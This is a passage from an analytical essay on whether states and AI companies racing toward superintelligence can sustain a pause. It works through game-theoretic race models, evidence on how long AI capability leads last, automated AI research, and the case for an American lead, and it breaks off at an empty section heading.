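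Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries choose again if it doesn't. A country can now promise to go slowly for as long as its rival does, and to accelerate permanently if the rival cheats. To simplify their condition, suppose both speeds bring in the same ordinary income until AGI arrives. Restraint then holds whenever c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B) multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. Cheating gives a country one round's head start before the rival responds, which is useful only if AGI arrives in that round.

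With the numbers in the table and a 10% chance of arrival, c has to exceed only 1.6, so two countries with a c of 10, which would have raced in the one-off game, can hold back. If the chance of arrival grows to 70%, c has to exceed 11.2, and the same two countries start racing. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues point out that it also requires each country to be able to detect when the other accelerates.

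### How bad would the catastrophe have to be?

In both models so far, a country that holds back while its rival races does nothing to reduce the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete for superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both. W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means winner-take-all. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

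Racing makes a state faster, but the fastest state doesn't always win. The parameter σ sets how much luck matters. When σ is 0.1 and two states are equally capable, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. In this case, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that a mutual pause becomes stable when C is above 2.59W − 1, and racing stops being stable when C is above 9.86W − 1.

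| Winner's advantage (W) | Mutual pause is stable when C is above | Mutual racing is no longer stable when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. With W at 1 and C at 5, for example, each state gets 0.5 if both pause, and a state that breaks the pause to race alone gets only 0.08. If both race, each gets −0.33, but neither has a reason to stop first because a state that pauses alone gets −0.43.

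The second threshold exists because a pause by one state now makes everyone slightly safer. The state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then under control, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction matters more to the state than the better odds of winning it gave up. In Tan's model, the follower has already lost, so it gains nothing from caution, and no value of D is high enough to change its decision.

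Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races.

Subversion can arise only when one state is ahead in capability. Suppose W is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. If both pause, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning, which it can raise to 38% by racing alone. The leader has much less to gain from racing. Under the paper's formulas, these two states are in Preemption when C, the severity of the catastrophe, is below about 1.4, in Subversion when it is between 1.4 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony above that. A lead can therefore make a pause easier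 or harder to keep, depending on C. If C is 2, two equal states could keep a pause going, but a laggard this far behind would race while the leader paused. If C is 5, the equal states might end up racing, while the unequal ones would not.

The thresholds depend heavily on luck. With equal states and W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. In their equations, though, σ determines how reliably the faster state wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary a similar parameter, decisiveness, which has a similar effect.

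The thresholds depend on W and C only through the fraction W/(1 + C), though this formulation is not in the paper. The fraction is the enmity of the 2013 model. Equal states can sustain a pause if their enmity is below 0.39, and they give up racing altogether if it is below 0.10.

The company in the earlier example had an enmity of 0.3 before its directors came to believe in lock-in, and 0.9 afterwards. Two such companies would move from Trust to Preemption. The directors valued winning at 100, a rival's win at 10 and a disaster at 0. A pause would become stable again only if they lowered the value of a disaster to about −133, and they would stop racing whatever the rival did only if they lowered it to about −788. A sufficiently bad disaster can therefore offset the belief in lock-in, but how bad it has to be depends on how much the directors dislike the prospect of losing.

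The model may make a pause look easier than it would be, partly because it assumes that a mutual pause still ends with one state winning. Each state keeps its half chance of getting superintelligence, and the winner's system is certain to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which prompted the paper, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. If that consensus never came, both states would be left with the status quo. A government that values the status quo less than an even chance of a safe win would find the pause less attractive than the model suggests.

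The other feature is the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained correspondingly less speed, a pause in a winner-take-all race would be stable only if C were above 2.9, rather than 1.6.

### Firms that watch each other

States and companies change how fast they develop AI over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, but only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

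An example with invented numbers shows how the danger affects firms' choices. Suppose safety knowledge keeps up with firms that go at half speed. Racing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and takes 20 from its rival's, and going at half speed has half of each effect. Profits then grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both go at half speed.

If the rate of disaster in a race is below 10% a year, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The extra ten points of growth are worth the danger, even to firms that could count on each other. Between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but one whose rival always races would lose 20 points of growth a year by slowing down alone, which is more than the danger costs it. Above 20%, pacing is still an equilibrium, and a strategy of always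 racing is not. (The danger rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, so the rate in question is the constant one that would do equal damage to the value of racing.)

The differences are small in the paper's example from the middle range. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Two level firms that paced forever would each get 0.40.

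High danger rules out constant racing because a leader can remove the danger by slowing down. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader that slows to the safe pace removes it completely until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't do this. If it stops racing, the rival still advances the technology and the danger is the same, so the risk of disaster again has no effect on its choice.

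The result also depends on how far behind safety has fallen. Even firms willing to pace will not wait if safety knowledge would take too long to catch up. The leader then races forever, so an agreement to pace could come too late.

In the version of the model where each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. For the invented numbers above, with profits discounted at 30% a year and a constant rate of disaster, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about six months if the danger is 11% a year and about three years if it is 15%. Below the middle range, pacing fails however short the lag. Above it, pacing can last however long the lag, but racing can also continue, because a firm that expects its rival to race in secret has no reason to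 stop.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a closely related problem, which is that a firm may not know whether its rival has stopped. In this model, stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends at or before a specific level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

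When the news travels slowly, the first firm to stop loses ground to a rival that is still developing, and the danger continues in the meantime. If it travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's main example, the news would have to take more than 15 units of time, while two firms that kept going would meet disaster after one unit on average. The delay has to be this long because getting the rival to stop is so valuable that even a small chance of it happening before disaster makes stopping worthwhile.

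Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with news taking two units of time on average, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the firms might stop at once or race to ruin. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. If the rate of disaster were roughly halved, to 0.55, the chance would have to be above 44% to rule out a race to ruin.

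Better monitoring can at first make it harder for the firms to agree to stop. If they put the chance of a willing rival at 8%, they can still agree to stop on a set date when news that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. When the news takes less time than that, each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6 units.

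### What the lock-in belief adds

The lock-in belief is mostly about the prize. Holding it means setting S near 0 in Tan's model and W near 1 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and it means a wider gap between A and B in the RAND study. These changes don't determine whether a shared catastrophe can restrain a race. In Tan's model, states face a trust dilemma over a wide range even when the follower gets nothing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal states can sustain a pause at W = 1 if C is above 1.6.

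The answer depends on whether the rival will go ahead regardless, and the lock-in belief has no direct bearing on that. Someone can be certain that the first superintelligence will determine the future and still think that China, or OpenAI, would slow down if others did.

Belief in winner-take-all lock-in does make Tan's assumption more plausible if a government thinks its rival shares that belief. A rival that wants the whole future and has little fear of losing control of its AI would race even if the government paused, so it would act like the type that never stops. The government then has good reason to race, but that reason depends on a guess about its rival's opinions. The rival could make the same guess about the government and also decide to race, and both could be wrong.

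Lock-in also weakens the threat of retaliation. Threatening to accelerate if a rival cheats deters cheating only if there is time to follow through, and a permanent winner can't be punished afterwards. Tan expects the end of a race to be unstable for a similar reason. Good monitoring would let a state relax while its rival is years from deployment, but a trailing state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. A long race could therefore be a trust dilemma for most of its length and become something worse near the end.

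Someone who is confident that the winner will get its way must also be fairly confident that the winner's AI won't escape its control. That implies a low risk, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely should believe only that the winner would shape the future if its AI obeyed, and should therefore place less value on finishing first.

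### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Opponents of a pause often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and an investment of more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues reply that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. They draw on earlier work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who called the race a trust dilemma.

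The objection about China is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is also the best response to a racing rival in a trust dilemma. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a state would still race if it were confident its rival had stopped.

An exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, quoted by Fudenberg and Koh, offers some evidence about companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either would prefer a pause by everyone to a race. The two dilemmas differ in whether a company would keep to the agreement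 if it could cheat without being caught, and nobody asked Hassabis or Amodei about that.

The behaviour of governments is just as hard to interpret. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction, and he considers this consistent with the cancellation effect. But states would also speed up if their leaders thought the danger was small, or if they were stuck in the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma they could have escaped.

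Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control (C) is rising, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, shows that people are worried, but not how they weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Their conclusion also depends on the winner's advantage (W) seeming no larger than before. But Abraham and colleagues point to the emphasis on national leadership in the White House's AI action plan of July 2025. If governments raised their estimate of W from 0.5 to 1, C would have to rise from 0.3 to 1.6 to keep a pause stable.

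The two states may fear losing to different degrees, and one with a strong enough fear can make both race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, suppose the first of two equally capable states has an enmity of 0.3, and the second, which believes in lock-in and dreads its rival's victory, has an enmity of 0.9. The second state races whatever the first does. The first would join a pause, but because its enmity is above 0.10, its best response to a racing rival is to race too.

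## Could the first developer really fix the long-run future?

Whether a state is right to fear that a rival could win permanently depends on how far ahead the first developer could get, how long it could keep that lead, and whether the developer's own wishes would then determine what happens. Only the first of these has much data behind it.

### How long have leads lasted?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI systems into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took first place in turn, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed there the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

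Companies have stayed ahead for longer than single models. The model that o1 overtook was OpenAI's own o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days. Its rivals may have been less than 194 days behind, because a company can keep a narrow lead by releasing a new model whenever a rival gets close. By Epoch's scores, Google took a little over three months to pass GPT-5, with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI took three weeks to pass Gemini 3 Pro. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, so even its lower figure is close to the longer of these two gaps.

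The gaps are also small in points. The top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so seven weeks of progress adds roughly two points. Some changes at the top are too small to show which model is ahead. The news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026, but Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

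Developers outside the leading group are a few months behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best models that anyone can download with the best that can't be downloaded. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points, up from three months in a similar comparison in October 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's data, came out in May 2026 with about the same score as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier, though both scores have margins of error several points wide.

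A company could be further ahead than its products suggest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. Epoch's index can't show how long a company has had a model before anyone else sees it. Lock-in depends on this private lead, because a company can use an AI for research without selling it.

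### Could automated research stretch a lead?

A small head start would matter much more if automated AI research turned it into a large one, which could happen especially fast if the improvements were all in software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that better training methods and model designs could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips, without waiting for new factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add that such an acceleration would probably concentrate power in one country or company. An acceleration that also involved chip design and manufacturing would spread it across many countries and industries.

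According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, on the DeepLearning.AI website, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released its coding tool. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and human researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of AI researchers' work breaks down into tasks of a few hours each, which current systems can increasingly do alone. He estimates a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

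All of these figures come from the companies or their staff, and writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which collects several of them, asks how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. Their answer depends on what happens when an improvement goes once around the loop:

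- Researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, so the same computing power goes further. On past trends, that adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- The better AI makes research more productive. How much more is the least certain number in the calculation.
- The extra research makes algorithms more efficient again, by about 1% for each 1% of extra research.

If each additional point on the index makes research 15% more productive, the first 1% improvement leads to another 1%, and progress can sustain itself. If the effect is smaller, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration fades.

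Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point currently makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15% a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

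But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. For example, if the first eight points had added 3% each and the last eight 15% each (invented numbers), productivity would still have grown only about fourfold, but the feedback would already have reached the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Two members of Cunningham's group wrote in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

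At present, then, a typical lead gives a company only a small advantage in research. Even on the generous estimate, a company two points ahead would have researchers about 19% more productive than its rival's, and the rival could offset that by hiring. Faster progress would widen the gap. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters an 8% chance, that effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. If the index also rose three times as fast, a seven-week lead would mean a gap of about six points instead of two, which is still less than the gap between open and closed models today. A seven-week lead would produce a 16-point gap only if progress were more than seven times as fast as it is now.

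Full automation of software research might make growth explosive. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), this happens within six years if AI also takes over 5% of research in other sectors. The simulation assumes automation that Cunningham and colleagues find is still incomplete, so the two results don't conflict. Cunningham and colleagues also list things that could stop an acceleration early, including shortages of good data and of chips for experiments, and local opposition, which helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the near term, they think an acceleration is more likely to be confined to fields such as software and mathematics, where an AI can check its own answers. The leader could then be years ahead in writing programs but only months ahead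 in anything that would let it control other countries.

### From better AI to power over other countries

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a decisive strategic advantage may depend on how far behind an actor's rivals are, whereas people who expect such an advantage often talk as if some level of AI would provide one over anybody with less. If capability came in numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate everyone at level 15 and still have no such power over a rival at level 29. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI advances will quickly turn into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and better AI does not immediately produce the factories to build them.

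Economic growth offers a more peaceful route. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, output can be used to make more workers. Bigger economies would then grow faster than small ones, which is not how growth works today. The essay illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Take two blocs that neither trade with nor copy from each other. One has 60% of world output and initially grows by 5% a year, and the other has 40% and grows by 3.3%. After 10 years the larger bloc has 67% of world output, after 18 years it has 86%, and just before the end of year 20 it has 98%. The formula then goes to infinity, so it must fail at some point, but the larger bloc could be dominant well before it does.

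Trade makes this much harder for one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow without trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

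Davidson finds it fairly convincing to object that other countries can copy what the leader invents. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to reproduce, even though the company published little about how it worked. Copying would probably continue after AGI, because AI needs factories, materials and people to be useful, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, which would include stopping its own companies from making very profitable sales.

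A single company would have to move even faster. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else before the monopoly ended. Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock at around $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, and later added that faster growth was more plausible if a software explosion came first. He calls the scenario unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

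### Would the lead last?

An actor with a large lead still has to stop others from closing it. The quickest way to catch up would be to steal the model's weights, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't currently prevent a capable state from doing so. On a five-level security scale, where a company at level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, people generally place AI companies at two or three. A few months of work would be very unlikely to get them to four or five. A rival can also train its own model on the leader's answers, which it can buy like any other customer. With either method, the rival would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale. A rival that saw its chance slipping away might also sabotage the leader's data centres, or even attack them with missiles.

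A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong, an online forum, argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced the human researchers, because no person would know the important secrets and human spies couldn't join a workforce made up entirely of AIs. The commenter adds that a leader deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world, the commenter thinks, if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is plausible after full automation, but the leader has to reach that point with human staff and today's security.

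Nuclear weapons protect a country that has fallen behind in everything else. To coerce a nuclear power by force, the leading country would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting nearly all of its weapons, because a few survivors could kill millions of people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously the possibility that AI will weaken deterrence, for example through fast autonomous attacks on the systems that control the weapons. But they treat this as a danger to everyone, since a state that merely suspects its deterrent is failing may put its forces on hair-trigger alert.

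A country could outgrow a nuclear power without disarming it, but its economic lead might disappear once it ran out of things to invent and others caught up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking unclaimed resources first, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. It is unclear whether other countries would let this happen, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

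### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from 1945 to August 1949, much longer than any lead in AI so far. Yet during those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The first Soviet bomb, built with the help of spies, closely copied an American design.

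The United States could have kept its monopoly only by stopping the Soviet programme, which would probably have meant war. For most of its monopoly it had no more than a few dozen bombs, while the Soviet army was the largest force in Europe. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own weapons. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, calls this a workable plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, at least in theory, but one that nobody was ever going to carry out.

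AI differs from the bomb in ways that make a lasting lead more likely. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, so the American lead did not compound. The AGI MacAskill describes could also run a police force and inspect laboratories, which a bomb can't do. The leader in AI might also be able to disable a rival's programme with cyberattacks that killed few people, so it would have less reason to hold back than the United States had in 1948.

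Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make a lasting lead in AI less likely. Even with stolen designs, Soviet engineers needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium, while a thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI almost at once. Several companies are within months of the leading developer, and the leading country's main rival already has nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a lead doesn't turn into control unless somebody is willing to use it, but it is weak evidence about how long a lead that kept growing would last.

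### What would the winner do with a year?

Gwern asks people who favour an AI race to suppose that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, and to say what it should do next. It could hack China's AI projects on a massive scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before China's own AGIs arrive. Under the last two options, the United States would not have locked in its lead by winning the race.

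Some supporters of a race might reply that the AGIs will think of something. Gwern considers this unserious, because the AGIs can't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. His objection is strong if the list of plans is complete. A year of very rapid research might add new ones, such as a missile defence that made threats against China much less risky. But someone who relies on that has to believe in a decisive lead and in a government bold enough to use it, and a bold government could also be dangerous to have in charge.

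Gwern also asks who "you" would be in a plan for what you will do with the lead. Companies would want to sell, and an elected government might lose office before it had finished. Many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies to dominate them. Forethought suggests that a small group that had seized power could manage the necessary effort more easily, since obedient AIs could run the government and much of the economy for it. Supporters of an American victory usually picture the country as it is now, with its constitution and elections. If the United States is most likely to fix the future through a coup, they should value an American victory less than they do.

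A coalition that tried to outgrow everyone else could itself split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might choose not to form the first bloc. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. The risk is lower for a single country, because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

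The winner also has to keep control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion, which is the best reason to expect a decisive lead, also makes loss of control more likely, because each system builds the next before anyone has had much time to check it. Even if the first AGI does what its makers intend, a later, more capable one might not, so the winner would have to succeed again with every successor it relied on. If it slowed down to check each system, its rivals would have time to catch up.

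### What a moderate probability does to the gap

The first developer could lock in the long-run future, but only if several things go right. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that it gets a decisive lead, a 50% chance that it could then make the lead permanent, and a 50% chance that it would agree on what to lock in and follow through. The chance of all three is 10%. The second and third estimates must assume that the earlier steps have happened, since an intelligence explosion fast enough to give a decisive lead would also make the lead easier to keep. None of the estimates should include the chance that the AI escapes, because the race models already count that as a disaster.

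Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their own doubts by changing one number in a table of payoffs. They lower the value of racing against a rival that holds back from 4 to 3, which is also what each side gets if both hold back. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, because it has no advantage when the rival holds back. They intended the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the change doesn't show how much doubt is needed to alter the result.

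In the earlier example, the company's directors rated outcomes from 0 for a disaster to 100 for winning, and they lowered the value of a rival's safe win from 70 to 10 once they were certain of lock-in. If they think the chance of lock-in is p, a rival's safe win is worth 70 − 60p to them, and their enmity is 0.3 + 0.6p. The table gives a rough idea of the chance of disaster if every competitor thinks the same way, based on the 2013 model with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities.

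| Chance of lock-in | Value of a rival's win | Winner-loser gap | Enmity | Disaster, two teams | Disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 0.30 | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 64 | 36 | 0.36 | 0% | 44% |
| 25% | 55 | 45 | 0.45 | 0% | 56% |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 17% | 67% |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 44% | 78% |

With two teams, the belief has no effect on safety until the chance of lock-in passes one in three. With five teams, every increase in that chance makes them less careful, and a 25% chance produces about half the extra danger that certainty would.

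These figures assume that lock-in makes losing worse without making winning better. If the directors thought a future fixed to their own liking was worth 1,000, a 10% chance of lock-in would raise the value of winning from 100 to 190, while a rival's win would be worth 64. The gap would be 126 instead of 36, and their enmity would be 0.66. Two such teams would run a 25% chance of disaster, more than the table shows for a 50% chance of lock-in.

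## Is racing rational for a state that holds the belief?

A government can accept that the first superintelligence would determine the long-run future and still doubt that racing is the best response. The best-known advocates of an American race think racing is the best response, and they want a lead partly for safety reasons.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, although Iraq had had plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects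 superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War, and he thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

He also fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force to lock in its rule permanently.

The lead is also supposed to leave time for caution. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems, which it could do with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. In his account, the United States would offer China a deal once China could see that it was going to lose. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology, and would get a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would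 interfere in its affairs.

Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies has a similar structure, in which the coalition would first gain military superiority and then offer generous terms. Amodei (2025) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration could establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. His company, Anthropic, recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months in *2028* (2026). Anthropic expects that if the United States and China were level, companies would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were far ahead.

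Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety. The publisher's summary of *The Bitter Struggle*, his 2026 book with Collins, another former official, says that democracies must not lose but that how they win may matter most.

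A state can get ahead by going faster or by slowing its rival down. In the race models, going faster means taking fewer precautions, but restricting a rival's supply of chips widens the gap without reducing precautions at home. Anthropic mainly recommends the second method. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A government that followed this advice could gain a lead without racing in the models' sense, though China might well respond as if it were racing.

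### What would have to happen for the lead to buy safety?

In the 2013 race model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. But a state that thinks the winner takes everything won't spend its whole lead on safety. If it thinks it must finish at least three months ahead, it can spend 21 months of a 24-month lead on safety, but none of a two-month lead.

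In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers stopped work for six months, they could lose that entire lead.

A national lead also allows for caution only if something makes the American companies slow down together, because companies currently decide whether to stop. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two races in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. The top model changes every couple of months, so an American company that stopped for six months would probably lose its place to another American company, however far behind China was.

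The leader could also lose its lead if someone stole its model's weights. Aschenbrenner warns that China could then get through an intelligence explosion first if it were willing to take less care. Spending longer on testing its best model gives a thief more time to steal it.

Finally, the government has to want to use its lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed it would, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, reports that when a reporter recently asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." It also describes his executive order of June 2026, which lets companies voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days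 before a wider release. That falls far short of a six-month stop. Buchanan seems aware of the difficulty. The summary of his interview in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* says that leadership in computing power gives the United States "time, not safety".

Some safety work may slow AI development too little to require a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, when the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If that is right, the United States can meet those demands without first building a bigger lead. The estimate doesn't cover a long pause during an intelligence explosion, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

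How close the race is doesn't settle the argument either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, Amodei cited it as a reason for the American government to act. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concluded from the same event that the rational response was to collaborate. When a rival is catching up, pursuing a lead becomes more urgent if one thinks it is still obtainable, and a poor plan otherwise.

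### Would a rival let it happen?

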